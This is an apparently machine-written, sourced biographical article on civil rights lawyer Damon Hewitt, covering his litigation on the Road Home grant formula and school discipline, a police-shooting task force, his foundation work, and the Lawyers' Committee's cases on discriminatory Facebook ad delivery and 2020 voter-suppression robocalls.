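# Damon Hewitt: civil rights lawyer and president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law

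## Who is Damon Hewitt, and what did he do as a civil rights litigator?

Damon T. Hewitt is an American civil rights lawyer and the president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit legal organisation in Washington, D.C., that he has led since 2021. In that role, he has pressed lawmakers to act against discriminatory algorithms. In August 2026, the organisation published his statement on the 61st anniversary of the Voting Rights Act. He came to the Lawyers' Committee from philanthropy, after more than a decade as a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF).

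LDF, which The Nation's *Janai Nelson* (2025) ranks as the country's premier civil rights law organisation, is separate from the NAACP despite the shared name. The Lawyers' Committee began in 1963, when President John F. Kennedy asked private lawyers to help fight racial discrimination. Such organisations bring lawsuits, argue for policy changes and work with lawyers from commercial firms, who are often unpaid. In December 2008, for example, the Lawyers' Committee, a Mississippi legal centre and the law firm Mintz Levin sued the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) for letting Mississippi move $570 million of hurricane recovery money from housing to a port expansion.

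Some of Hewitt's main work at LDF relied on the legal theory of disparate impact. Under this theory, a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2010), a case Hewitt worked on, Judge Henry H. Kennedy Jr. of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia laid out one common form of the test. The plaintiff first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately burdens the group. The defendant must then prove that the practice serves a legitimate interest and that no alternative would serve that interest with less discriminatory effect.

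### Education and the school-to-prison pipeline

Hewitt comes from New Orleans. He earned a political science degree at Louisiana State University and a law degree at the University of Pennsylvania, then clerked for Judge Eric L. Clay of the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Damon Hewitt Named Next President and Executive Director of National Lawyers Committee*. That announcement gives no dates for these, but Penn Law Journal's *Law Alumni Society Honors Seven Leaders in Their Fields* lists him in the law school's class of 2000. Skadden Fellowships' *Damon Hewitt Helps File Complaint Claiming Discrimination in School Admittance Policy* (2012) lists him in the 2001 class of fellows, so he probably clerked in the year between. His employer's biographies don't give a year for the Louisiana State degree either.

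Hewitt started at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) on a Skadden Fellowship, through which a large law firm pays new lawyers to work in the public interest. He eventually ran LDF's education practice. His official Lawyers' Committee biography, *Damon Hewitt*, credits him with pioneering LDF's work on the school-to-prison pipeline, the policies, such as suspensions and arrests at school, that move pupils from classrooms into the justice system.

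He set out his thinking on the subject in *The School-to-Prison Pipeline*, a book he wrote with two other lawyers (Kim, Losen and Hewitt, 2010). They describe a pipeline with many entry points, the first being under-resourced schools, and they blame institutions rather than children. Crowded classrooms, racial and economic isolation, weak teaching and a shortage of counsellors leave pupils disengaged and more likely to drop out, and dropping out makes a later court appearance more likely. They also point to a perverse incentive in test-based accountability, because a school judged on its average score can raise it by pushing out its weakest pupils. The pupils who lose most are often those who need the most support, including poor children, children of colour, children in foster care and children with disabilities.

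Because the pipeline results from so many separate decisions, there is no single defendant to sue and no single law to invoke. In the book, Kim and colleagues therefore take the entry points one at a time, reviewing the current law on each and proposing legal theories and remedies. Chapters cover the right to education, unlawful discrimination, disability, suspension and expulsion, disciplinary alternative schools, criminal charges for misconduct at school, and the juvenile courts. It is a litigator's book, based on the premise that courts can do a good deal about a problem that starts with money and staffing.

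Hewitt also worked on school admissions. In September 2012, LDF and other groups filed a federal complaint saying that New York City's selective high schools disproportionately excluded Black and Hispanic students by admitting pupils solely on the basis of one standardised test. Hewitt told a local television station that the city was in effect telling applicants "your grades are irrelevant, your work is irrelevant", and that this was unfair to students of all races. His remark bears on the second half of the disparate impact test, because a school system that ignores grades has to justify relying on the exam alone.

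### The Road Home case

In 2005, Hurricanes Katrina and Rita destroyed or severely damaged about 123,000 owner-occupied homes in Louisiana. Hewitt coordinated LDF's response and set up a satellite office in New Orleans, where he worked on education, policing and fair housing. His future employer, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, was also active in the city. In its Katrina report, the Lawyers' Committee (2010) wrote that it had partnered in December 2005 with the Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center, which later became the first-named plaintiff in LDF's largest case from the storm.

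That case was about Road Home, a programme through which Louisiana gave federal money to homeowners. The state set aside about $11 billion for it. Owners who wanted to repair or rebuild on the same site applied for an Option 1 grant. The federal appeals court in Washington described the formula in *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. HUD* (2011). Officials took either the home's value before the storm or the cost of rebuilding it, whichever was smaller. They subtracted any money the owner had received from insurance or from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and they took off a 30 per cent penalty if the owner had carried no home insurance. No grant could exceed $150,000. Owners with incomes at or below 80 per cent of the area median could also claim a supplement, at first limited to $50,000.

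In a hypothetical case, two houses each need $120,000 of repairs, but one was worth $180,000 before the storm and the other $70,000. Before any adjustment for insurance, FEMA money, the penalty or the supplement, the first owner receives the full $120,000. The second receives only $70,000, the house's pre-storm value, and has to find the other $50,000. A full supplement would be just enough to close that gap for a low-income owner, but an owner slightly over the income limit would get no supplement.

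The actual shortfalls could be much larger. According to the complaint, Edward Randolph, one of five Black homeowners who sued, received $16,650, $173,193 less than the cost of the damage to his home. Almarie Ford received $3,468 and was $156,073 short. Some grants were so small partly because insurance and other aid were deducted.

The homeowners, the New Orleans group and the National Fair Housing Alliance sued HUD and the head of the Louisiana Recovery Authority, the state agency in charge, on November 12, 2008. They sued on behalf of more than 20,000 families, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Greater New Orleans Fair Housing Action Center v. US Dept. of Housing*. They relied mainly on the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against housing discrimination. They argued that homes in the city's Black neighbourhoods tended to have lower market values than similar homes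 in white ones, so a formula capped at market value would leave Black owners further short of the cost of rebuilding.

The plaintiffs' main evidence was a 2008 study by the research organisation PolicyLink. After counting grants, insurance and FEMA money, the study found that Black recipients were on average $39,082 short of what they needed to rebuild, compared with $30,863 for white recipients. The average gap was nearly $50,000 for owners whose grants were based on their home's pre-storm value and about $14,000 for those whose grants were based on rebuilding cost. The plaintiffs could also cite Paul Rainwater, a former head of the state agency, who had told a congressional subcommittee he was "sure" that Black owners were more likely than white owners to get the value-based award.

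Kennedy thought the plaintiffs were probably right about discrimination but ruled against them. They had asked him to freeze Road Home's unspent money so that some would be left for recalculated grants if they won. He refused in June 2010. In his opinion a week later, he found a "strong inference" that awards to Black owners fell further short of repair costs, and he noted that the state had offered no legitimate reason for considering pre-storm values. However, he concluded that the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution barred the freeze, because it stops federal courts from making a state pay for its past wrongs out of its treasury. The plaintiffs argued that this was Congress's money, but Kennedy held that funds a state agency was spending counted as the state's.

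State officials settled on pre-storm value in negotiations with leaders in Congress and the White House, who were worried about federal spending and corruption in Louisiana, according to ProPublica's later investigation, *Why Louisiana Road Home Program Based Grants on Home Values*. It is unclear whether a court would have accepted those concerns as a justification for the formula. The investigation concluded that the formula hurt poor neighbourhoods, most of which in New Orleans were majority Black. The federal government no longer allows home values to determine rebuilding aid.

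In August 2010 the plaintiffs won a narrower order, which barred Louisiana from using pre-storm value to calculate grants it had yet to make. The Legal Defense Fund called the order a victory but acknowledged that it did nothing for families who had already received their grants. Nearly all families had already received theirs. By the state's count, only 141 Black applicants in Orleans Parish, which covers New Orleans, were still waiting for a first grant and ineligible for the supplement, and many of their applications were incomplete or dormant.

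The appeals court had frozen the unspent funds in September 2010 while it considered the case. On March 29, 2011, one day after the parties told the judges they were in serious settlement talks, it lifted the freeze and ruled for the state on both requests. In the opinion that followed, Judge Stephen Williams, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a court must judge such a formula as a whole and across the entire state, because one element might hurt Black owners while another helped them. For instance, Black owners had less insurance on average, so the state deducted less from their grants.

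Williams also rejected the plaintiffs' measure, the gap between an owner's resources and the rebuilding cost. He called it "a completely artificial metric", partly because it depended on the size of the house a person used to own and not on present need. PolicyLink's own figures showed that Black recipients got larger grants on average than white recipients. The figures were also out of date, because Louisiana had lifted the $50,000 limit on the supplement in October 2009. Judge Judith Rogers agreed with the result on the narrower ground that a factual premise of the plaintiffs' request was no longer true.

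The two courts differed mostly over what to compare. Grant size is a poor measure of whether people could go home, since someone who receives a larger grant can still face a larger shortfall, and Williams declined to endorse it as the right benchmark. His point about the outdated figures is harder to answer. Neither court held a trial, and both were deciding only whether the plaintiffs were likely enough to win to justify an interim order.

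The case ended in July 2011. Louisiana would pay an estimated $62 million to homeowners in the four worst-hit parishes who had received grants based on home value and still could not finish repairs and move back in, according to HUD's *Approximately 1,300 homeowners in four parishes to receive $62 million* (2011). To qualify, an owner's home had to have been at or below the 55th percentile of pre-storm value for its parish. Under the *Settlement Agreement*, the defendants admitted no liability, each side paid its own legal costs, and the plaintiffs gave up the right to bring the same claims again.

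Hewitt's biography credits the case with having "catalyzed nearly $500M in new relief for Louisiana homeowners". This best matches the $470 million that the state had by then paid to 13,361 low- and moderate-income households as a result of lifting the limit on the supplement, not the $62 million. HUD added the two sums together and got more than half a billion dollars. Louisiana lifted the limit eleven months after the plaintiffs sued. No court ordered the change, and neither the agreement nor HUD's announcement attributes it to the lawsuit. "Catalyzed" is still plausible, because the change gave low-income owners, in Williams's words, "the relief requested by plaintiffs", and it reached most of the Black New Orleans homeowners whom the plaintiffs hoped to represent.

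Hewitt worked on the case as part of a team. Two orders from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Fair Housing Action Center v. Housing & Urban Dev* (2010) and *Greater New Orleans v. U.S. Dept. of Housing* (2010), list him first among three LDF lawyers, alongside lawyers from the private firms Cohen Milstein and WilmerHale. Joseph Sellers of Cohen Milstein argued the appeal, and the appeal briefs do not list Hewitt. The Lawyers' Committee calls the case one of his most important and says he was lead counsel on various LDF matters, but it does not say he led this one.

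### The task force on police-on-police shootings

While the Road Home suit was under way, Hewitt also directed an inquiry for New York State. On May 28, 2009, a New York City policeman shot and killed Omar Edwards, an off-duty Black officer who was chasing a man who had broken into his car. Sixteen months earlier, officers from another department had killed Christopher Ridley, an off-duty Black officer from Mount Vernon, as he held a suspect. Governor David Paterson then created a task force and, in *Executive order no. 23*, told it to study how such confrontations happen, including those between officers of different races, and how to prevent them. Christopher Stone, a Harvard professor of criminal justice, chaired the panel. Hewitt was its executive director and led a small research staff, but only the appointed members could approve the recommendations.

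*Reducing Inherent Danger*, the report of the New York State Task Force on Police-on-Police Shootings, came out in May 2010. The task force examined 26 deaths across the United States between 1981 and 2009 in which police had killed a fellow officer they mistook for a criminal. It also collected more than 300 accounts of confrontations from serving and retired officers, held three public hearings and commissioned interviews with ten scholars of policing.

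The deaths of off-duty officers showed a racial pattern, while those of undercover and plainclothes officers showed no obvious one. The panel found that nine off-duty officers of colour had been killed this way since 1982, but it could find no white off-duty officer who had. To explain the difference, it drew on laboratory research in which both police and members of the public fired faster at armed Black figures than at armed white ones in on-screen simulations. The panel concluded that unconscious bias plays a part in decisions to fire by officers of every race, and the Associated Press reported this finding in *Race a factor in police 'friendly fire'* (2010).

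A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, accused the panel of "fitting nonexistent evidence to a predetermined conclusion". That goes too far, because the simulations are some evidence. But nine deaths in about 27 years is a small number, and a count of deaths cannot separate bias from other possible causes, such as differences in how often officers step in while off duty or where they do so. The panel cited no specific evidence of bias in the Edwards and Ridley shootings.

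Several of the panel's nine recommendations would make sense even if the critic were right. These included common rules for when and how off-duty officers should act and how both officers should behave in a confrontation, regular practice of those rules through role-play, and mandatory statewide reporting whenever police fire a gun. Others depended on the finding about race, above all the call for federal and state governments to speed up testing and training that would measurably reduce unconscious bias in decisions to shoot.

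## How did he move from philanthropy to leading the Lawyers' Committee?

Hewitt was still speaking for LDF about New York City's selective high schools in September 2012. By June 2014 he had left and was a senior adviser at the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network of the investor George Soros. Its president was Christopher Stone, who had chaired the New York task force while Hewitt ran its staff. According to the Lawyers' Committee, Hewitt coordinated special projects at the foundations, including funders' responses to the unrest that followed police killings in Ferguson, Missouri, and Baltimore.

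### Money for Ferguson

A police officer in Ferguson, a suburb of St. Louis, killed Michael Brown in August 2014, and protests continued into the winter. *Investments for Change* (2015), the annual review of the Executives' Alliance, includes the grants that followed. Hewitt was running the Alliance, a network of foundations, by then.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Society Foundations | $2 million | National database of police stops and use of force |
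| Open Society Foundations | $900,000 | St. Louis groups seeking police reform |
| Public Welfare Foundation | $125,000 | Grassroots organising |
| Deaconess Foundation | $100,000 | Youth advocacy in Missouri |
| Missouri Foundation for Health | $100,000 | Grassroots organising |
| Missouri Foundation for Health | $100,000 | The Ferguson Commission, which studied the causes of the unrest |
| Schott Foundation | $50,000 | Grassroots organising |
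| W.K. Kellogg Foundation | $50,000 | A gathering of organisers, clergy and artists after the grand jury's decision |

(The Public Welfare Foundation's figure is missing a digit in the review, so $125,000 is the likeliest reading.)

These grants total about $3.4 million, of which about $1.4 million was for work in Missouri. Most of the rest paid for the database, which the Center for Policing Equity was to build with more than 50 police departments. The Open Society Foundations' *The Lasting Campaign for Black Male Achievement* puts the foundations' spending on the Ferguson groups and the database at $2.5 million, compared with $2.9 million in the review. The difference may only reflect a later commitment.

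The network also held emergency briefing calls for its members and a strategy session in Ferguson. Before the grand jury decided whether to charge the officer, dozens of foundation chief executives published an open letter urging officials to protect peaceful protesters. The Alliance did not link Hewitt by name to any of the grants, so his part in any one of them is uncertain. The funders' response in Baltimore is even harder to trace, because the unrest there came in April 2015, two months after the review, and the Lawyers' Committee gives no figure for the response.

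### The Executives' Alliance and the 2014 report

The network's full name was the Executives' Alliance to Expand Opportunities for Boys and Men of Color. It started in April 2013 and had more than 40 member foundations by early 2015, from large national ones such as Ford and Robert Wood Johnson to community foundations in Denver and Buffalo. Robert Ross of the California Endowment and Tonya Allen of the Skillman Foundation chaired its governing committee. Hewitt was its first executive director. The review lists him in that role but gives his affiliation as Open Society, so he seems to have held both jobs at once, although his biographies present them as separate posts.

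Member foundations mostly chose their own recipients and paid from their own budgets, but their presidents agreed on shared goals and were supposed to hold one another to them. The network presumably recruited presidents because they can redirect a foundation's money in ways programme officers can't. The foundations sometimes pooled money too. Three of them supplied most of the funding for a $10 million, three-year research project on what improves life outcomes for boys and men of colour. Several others paid into the Just and Fair Schools Fund, which backed local campaigns against harsh school discipline.

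In February 2014, when the Alliance was almost a year old, President Barack Obama launched My Brother's Keeper, an initiative to widen opportunity for young men of colour. Several Alliance members stood with Obama at the launch and pledged at least $200 million over five years. The foundations kept control of that money and worked on what they called a "parallel track" with the White House. The National Urban League's speaker biography, *Damon T. Hewitt*, describes him as philanthropy's chief liaison to the White House on policy for this group.

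His clearest work from this period is *A Time for Action*, a report that eleven foundations issued in June 2014, a week after Obama's task force published its own recommendations. Hewitt led the team of staff from all eleven foundations that developed it, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Time for Action*. All the foundations except Bloomberg Philanthropies were on the Alliance's membership list the following February.

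The report called for joint public and private action on health, education, careers and justice. It also recommended that funders support young leaders, work through particular local communities, make more use of data, and counter portrayals that blame young men for having few options. Its main argument, which Hewitt's book on the school-to-prison pipeline also makes, was that institutions needed to change more than the young people did.

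The foundations committed $194 million to the plan over three years. Over $81 million was for juvenile and criminal justice reform and $55 million for reducing suspensions, expulsions and arrests at school. These two initiatives, which address both ends of the school-to-prison pipeline, accounted for 70 per cent of the money. The rest went to changing public narratives (over $26 million), matching funds for local communities (over $21 million) and making Open Society's Campaign for Black Male Achievement an independent organisation (over $11 million). The Open Society Foundations promised more than $30 million toward the overall plan, and $14 million over four years for school discipline reform.

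Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, told a conference of funders that the core of the project was "a very controversial, very combustible issue". Hewitt was more guarded and called the report "an important first step on a much longer journey".

### Did the Alliance launch $200 million in grants?

When the Lawyers' Committee appointed Hewitt in 2021, it said he had "helped incubate, coordinate, and launch" more than $200 million in collaborative grantmaking. The National Urban League went further in 2026, saying the Alliance itself launched this grantmaking under his leadership.

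The Alliance's review supports the first wording better. Its $200 million was a five-year pledge that member foundations made at the White House, before Hewitt is first documented as the network's director. By February 2015, those foundations and other members had invested at least half of it. Every grant whose size the review gives came from a named foundation or a fund shared by several foundations, rather than from money held by the Alliance itself.

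It is also unclear how much of the money was new. The review includes some programmes that were older than the pledge, such as a JPMorgan Chase fellowship that began in 2010 and a Lumina Foundation project on college attainment from 2013. Some of the funders it lists, such as the Prudential Foundation, were not members. The $194 million of June 2014 probably overlaps with the $200 million, so adding them would count some money twice. Still, the review covers only the first year of the pledge, and members' spending could easily have passed $200 million while Hewitt was in charge. It is fair to say that he coordinated that spending, but he did not give the money himself.

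The Alliance reported that suspensions in California had fallen 27 per cent over three years in which the California Endowment put $7.5 million into discipline reform. It also reported that graduation rates for Black male students in Oakland had risen from 42 to 57 per cent. These are large changes, but the review does not compare them with results in similar places that lacked the funding, and California had changed its law on suspensions in the meantime.

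### The succession of 2021

Hewitt joined the Lawyers' Committee as executive vice president in 2019, according to his speaker biography for the Eradicate Hate summit (2025). The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Lawyers Committee For Civil Rights Under Law* don't fully confirm that date, because he is missing from the 2019 list of officers and highly paid staff and appears on the next one, with a salary of $214,572. A start late in 2019 would fit both sources, since he would have earned little there before the year ended.

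His boss was Kristen Clarke, whom President Joe Biden nominated in 2021 to run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces federal laws against discrimination. The Senate Judiciary Committee split 11–11 on her nomination on May 13, so the majority leader had to use a special motion to bring it to the floor, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Judiciary Committee Advance Nominations Of Kristen Clarke & Todd Kim* (2021). Axios' *Senate confirms Kristen Clarke to lead DOJ's Civil Rights Division* (2021) reported that the full Senate confirmed her 51–48 twelve days later.

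Opponents objected to a 1994 letter satirising claims in *The Bell Curve*, a book about racial differences in IQ scores, and to her call to redirect police money to social services, according to the ABA Journal's *Afternoon Briefs*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called her "completely unfit" for the post and accused her of disgust for law enforcement, in a statement quoted in WitnessLA's *Civil Rights Watch*. Hewitt, by then acting president, replied on the day of the committee vote that some of the country's largest law enforcement groups supported her, in the Lawyers' Committee's *Senate Judiciary Committee Splits Vote Along Party Lines on Assistant Attorney General* (2021).

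The Lawyers' Committee later credited Hewitt with coordinating the civil rights movement's support for Clarke. It is hard to judge how much this affected the outcome, since Susan Collins of Maine was the only Republican to vote for her, and Democrats could have confirmed her without Collins. Hewitt was also campaigning for his own boss, whose confirmation would open up the job he was filling temporarily.

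The board's executive committee announced his permanent appointment the week after the vote. Shira Scheindlin, a retired federal judge and co-chair of the board, cited his experience in defending civil rights and his strong relationships with other civil rights organisations. Joseph West, the other co-chair, expected him to keep up the organisation's legal strategies and build its partnerships with private lawyers. Both valued continuity and Hewitt's ability to work across organisations, which he had practised for years in philanthropy.

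### His presidency: voting, policing and the independence of lawyers

When Hewitt became president, the Lawyers' Committee had far more money than when he joined it. Annual revenue rose from $13.2 million in 2019 to $42.3 million in 2020, the year of the protests over George Floyd's murder, and was still $38.1 million in 2021. It fell to $16.7 million in 2023, when the organisation spent $7.2 million more than it took in. By 2024 the deficit was down to $1.8 million, and the organisation had $65.1 million in net assets, about four times as much as at the end of 2019.

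Voting was already central to the Lawyers' Committee's work. It convenes Election Protection, a nonpartisan coalition that runs voter hotlines, including 866-OUR-VOTE. In September 2021 it sued in Texas on behalf of the state conference of the NAACP, Common Cause Texas and individual voters over Senate Bill 1, which ended drive-through and overnight voting and tightened the rules for postal ballots. The Skadden Foundation's *Damon Hewitt Brings SB1 Voter Suppression Lawsuit* (2021) reprinted a statement in which Hewitt said that legislators "know exactly what they are trying to do", which he said was to disenfranchise Black, Latino and other voters of colour. By alleging intent, he went further than the disparate impact claim in the Road Home case. Governor Greg Abbott defended the law as a protection against fraud.

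The dispute that most directly concerned the organisation began on March 21, 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum on Preventing Abuses of the Legal System and the Federal Courts* (2025), President Donald Trump told the attorney general to seek sanctions against lawyers and firms that bring "frivolous, unreasonable, and vexatious litigation" against the government. He also ordered a review of lawyers' and firms' conduct in cases against the government over the previous eight years, which included nearly all of his first term. If the attorney general found misconduct, the attorney general was to recommend further penalties to the president, such as ending a firm's federal contracts or reassessing its lawyers' security clearances.

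The administration argued that lawyers were breaking existing rules with impunity. In its memorandum, it cited Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which bars filings that are frivolous or meant to harass. It accused the volunteer practices of large law firms of coaching asylum seekers to lie, and Marc Elias, a prominent Democratic election lawyer, of involvement in a false dossier about Trump. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the policy as accountability for illegal or unethical conduct.

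Hewitt responded the next day in the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Denounces President Trump's Unprecedented Assault on the Legal System*. He argued that the real purpose was to scare lawyers away from such cases, leaving people the government had wronged with "nowhere to turn for help". He urged law firms to speak out, or to "at least stand up for yourselves". His group also joined 21 others in condemning the memo, according to the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Nearly Two Dozen Leading Civil Rights Groups Condemn Trump Administration Memo* (2025).

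Hewitt's complaint that lawyers should not "be punished for winning" doesn't match the memorandum's text, since a winning case is hardly ever frivolous. His argument about deterrence is stronger. Under Rule 11, a judge decides whether a lawyer has misbehaved, and the lawyer can contest it, but under the memorandum, a finding by the attorney general, who represents the other side in these lawsuits, was enough to put a firm's contracts at risk. A firm with a lot of government business might reasonably drop a volunteer case that it expected to win.

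That would hurt the Lawyers' Committee more than most, because it depends on donated work from such firms. In 2021 it had a 218-member advisory board from leading law firms, companies and universities, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *National Lawyers' Committee Welcomes Five New Board Members from the Private Bar*. The American Bar Association sued in June 2025 over what it called a policy of intimidating lawyers and law firms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Presidential Memorandum on Preventing Abuses of the Legal System*.

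Meanwhile, the government was doing less to enforce civil rights. Clarke's former division lost about 75 per cent of its attorneys between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026). Hewitt told supporters in his group's annual report that it was "picking the right fights to make the maximum impact" (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026).

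One of those fights was in Lexington, a small, mostly Black city in Mississippi. The Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group JULIAN and volunteer lawyers from Willkie Farr & Gallagher had represented 16 Black plaintiffs who accused the city's police of violating their constitutional rights. On December 1, 2026, after the Lawyers' Committee and its allies testified before the city's aldermen, Lexington adopted a plan to certify and train its officers promptly. It also created a civilian board to review complaints and forgave about $1.7 million in unpaid fines and fees.

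The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lexington, Mississippi Adopts Police Reforms and Approves $1.7 Million in Fines* (2026) describes those fines as unlawful, which is the plaintiffs' position. JULIAN deserves much of the credit, since it had organised lawsuits and boycotts over the city's policing. The debt relief is the easiest part to quantify. The effect of the other two measures will depend on how the city carries them out and how much power the new board has over officers.

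## How did technology and AI enter the Lawyers' Committee's agenda?

The Lawyers' Committee was working on discriminatory technology before Hewitt led it. Under Kristen Clarke, it wrote the Online Civil Rights and Privacy Act with Free Press Action, a group that campaigns on media and internet policy. The act was a model bill, drafted in full for legislators to adopt in whole or in part. Free Press Action's announcement is undated, but the bill probably came out in early 2019, before Hewitt joined the staff.

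The bill would have banned deceptive voter suppression and discrimination in economic opportunities and in online businesses that serve the public. Companies would have had to audit their data processing for discrimination, use personal data only for disclosed and foreseeable purposes, and let people see and control the data held about them. Clarke argued that civil rights laws had dealt with these problems in brick-and-mortar commerce and "were never intended to omit the digital public square". Privacy rules fit in such a bill because a company needs personal data to sort people by race, sex, or traits closely linked to either.

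The Digital Justice Initiative, the organisation's programme on these issues, also predates Hewitt's presidency. Its exact start date is unclear, but David Brody was its lead attorney by October 2020, when the Lawyers' Committee quoted him on a court order against deceptive robocalls. The Lawyers' Committee's *Netroots Nation 2025* (2025) lists the initiative's areas of work as exploitative data practices, discriminatory algorithms, surveillance by governments and companies, disinformation and online hate.

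Much of the Initiative's court work consists of amicus briefs, in which an outside group advises a court on a dispute between other parties. The Lawyers' Committee's *Litigation* page lists several. In *Freedom Watch v. Google*, the organisation argued that the District of Columbia's anti-discrimination law applied to online businesses. The federal appeals court disagreed, but the District's council then changed the law to cover online businesses. In another brief, the organisation argued that background-check companies that operate through a website must still let people correct their records.

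### Discrimination in online advertising

Several of the briefs concern Facebook and algorithmic discrimination, which means unequal treatment or results for protected groups when a computer system makes or informs decisions. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2020) filed one in July 2020 in *Opiotennione v. Facebook*, a federal case in California, and another in March 2021 in *Liapes v. Facebook*, a state case. Both trial judges sided with Facebook.

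Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, wanted to see insurance advertisements and alleged that Facebook had kept them from her because of her age and sex. When she appealed, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and others filed a new brief explaining how Facebook decides who sees an advertisement.

The process has two stages. In the targeting stage, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement. Facebook's standard form includes everyone by default, but drop-down menus let the advertiser exclude people by age or gender. An advertiser can also upload a list of existing customers, and Facebook will find other users who resemble them, a group it calls a Lookalike Audience. If the customers are mostly of one sex, the new audience will be too. In a study by Sapiezynski and colleagues, cited in the brief, an advertisement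 based on an all-female list went to an audience that was 96.1 per cent women.

In the delivery stage, Facebook chooses which eligible users see the advertisement, since there is rarely enough space or money to reach all of them. Its algorithm predicts who is most likely to respond, using the advertisement's content, each user's characteristics and past behaviour, and the behaviour of other users. An employer who asks to reach everyone can therefore still reach a skewed audience.

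Researchers tested this by buying job advertisements without choosing a gender. In an experiment by Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, Facebook showed an advertisement for truck drivers to men 13 times as often as to women, and an advertisement for childcare workers to women 25 times as often as to men. Ali and colleagues used the same targeting criteria for several jobs. The audience for their lumber industry advertisements was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for their supermarket cashier advertisements was 85 per cent female, and the audience for their taxi company advertisements was 75 per cent Black.

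These experiments are good evidence that the skew comes from Facebook's system rather than the advertiser's choices. They are weaker evidence of intent, since the algorithm may have predicted, perhaps correctly, that more men would click on an ad for a trucking job. The Lawyers' Committee replied that such predictions wrongly treat the results of past discrimination as preferences. Even a prediction that is accurate for women in general can keep a woman who wants to drive a truck from seeing the ad.

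Intent mattered in *Liapes* because the plaintiff sued under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which is aimed mainly at intentional discrimination. Unlike Hewitt's clients in the Road Home case, she could not rely on disparate impact alone. Her claim about ad targeting was easier to make because Facebook's own menus offered age and gender as options. The Lawyers' Committee argued that the law also covered ad delivery because Facebook had designed the algorithm and was responsible for what it did.

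Facebook compared its tools to placing a clothing advertisement in *Vogue*. The Lawyers' Committee responded in its brief that a man can buy *Vogue* and see the advertisement, but a Facebook user outside an advertisement's chosen audience will never receive it and may not know it exists. Facebook also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Lawyers' Committee argued that Liapes was suing over Facebook's own choice of audience, not over anything the insurers had written.

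The appeals court voted 3–0 to reinstate the suit in September 2023. Justice Victor Rodriguez wrote that "Facebook, not the advertisers, classifies users based on their age and gender", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *'Watershed decision' says Facebook can be sued for steering ads*. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2024, according to Outten & Golden, the law firm that represents Liapes. The appeals court's ruling meant only that her allegations could support a claim if she proved them. It is unclear whether the case has since settled or gone to trial.

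By then, Facebook had changed its advertising system three times under legal pressure.

| Year and other party | Advertisements covered | What Facebook agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Washington State's attorney general | Housing, jobs, credit, insurance and public accommodations | Stop excluding users by race, national origin, disability and some other traits, but not by age or gender |
| 2019, civil rights groups | Housing, jobs and credit | Stop explicit targeting by protected traits, including age and gender, and limit Lookalike Audiences |
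| 2022, US Justice Department | Housing | Stop offering Lookalike Audiences and reduce sex and racial disparities in delivery |

None of these agreements stopped insurers from targeting ads by age and gender, so Liapes could still sue over the practice. The 2022 settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company, was the only one of the three to address ad delivery. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the people who see a housing ad more closely match the eligible audience in sex and race. It also said it would voluntarily extend the changes to job and credit ads. Court oversight of the settlement was due to end in June 2026, and it is unclear whether Meta has kept the system since.

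Targeted advertising is also a voting issue. Hewitt cited a Channel 4 News investigation into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign in *Questions from Senator Thom Tillis for Damon Hewitt*, his written answers after a December 2023 hearing. The investigation found that the campaign's data team had put 3.5 million Black voters in a category of people to deter from voting, and had used the category to target Facebook advertisements. Hewitt noted that outsiders did not know the full extent of the targeting because there was no public record of who had seen which advertisements.

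### The robocalls of 2020

The organisation's main case about technology and voting involved much simpler tools. In the summer of 2020, Washington lobbyist Jack Burkman and political operative Jacob Wohl set out to discourage voting by mail. Wohl hired a Black voice actress through Craigslist to record a message and suggested sending it to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities, according to the federal court's 2023 ruling, published on FindLaw as *Decision and Order*.

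On August 26, 2020, a California company sent the recording to 85,307 phone numbers, in areas including Detroit, Cleveland, Philadelphia and New York. The speaker called herself Tamika Taylor and said she was from Project 1599, a "civil rights organization" founded by Burkman and Wohl. She said that if people voted by mail, police would use their information to track down old warrants, credit card companies would use it to collect debts, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted it to track people for mandatory vaccines. She ended by telling listeners not to be "finessed into giving your private information to the man".

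New York's top election officials knew of no such database, and state law barred using voter registration records for anything but elections. The message still worried some people who heard it. Andrea Sferes, who had medical debt, found it "highly persuasive". Gene Steinberg, who had a past conviction, voted in person that year but later had himself removed from the voter rolls so that nobody could use his information to intimidate him.

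Burkman paid the company $1,000, or about 1.2 cents a call. The actress received at most $300, which brings the total to no more than about 1.5 cents a call. The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a nonprofit that encourages Black Americans to vote, diverted between $10,000 and $20,000 worth of staff time and technology to correcting the claims, at least ten times what Burkman paid the company.

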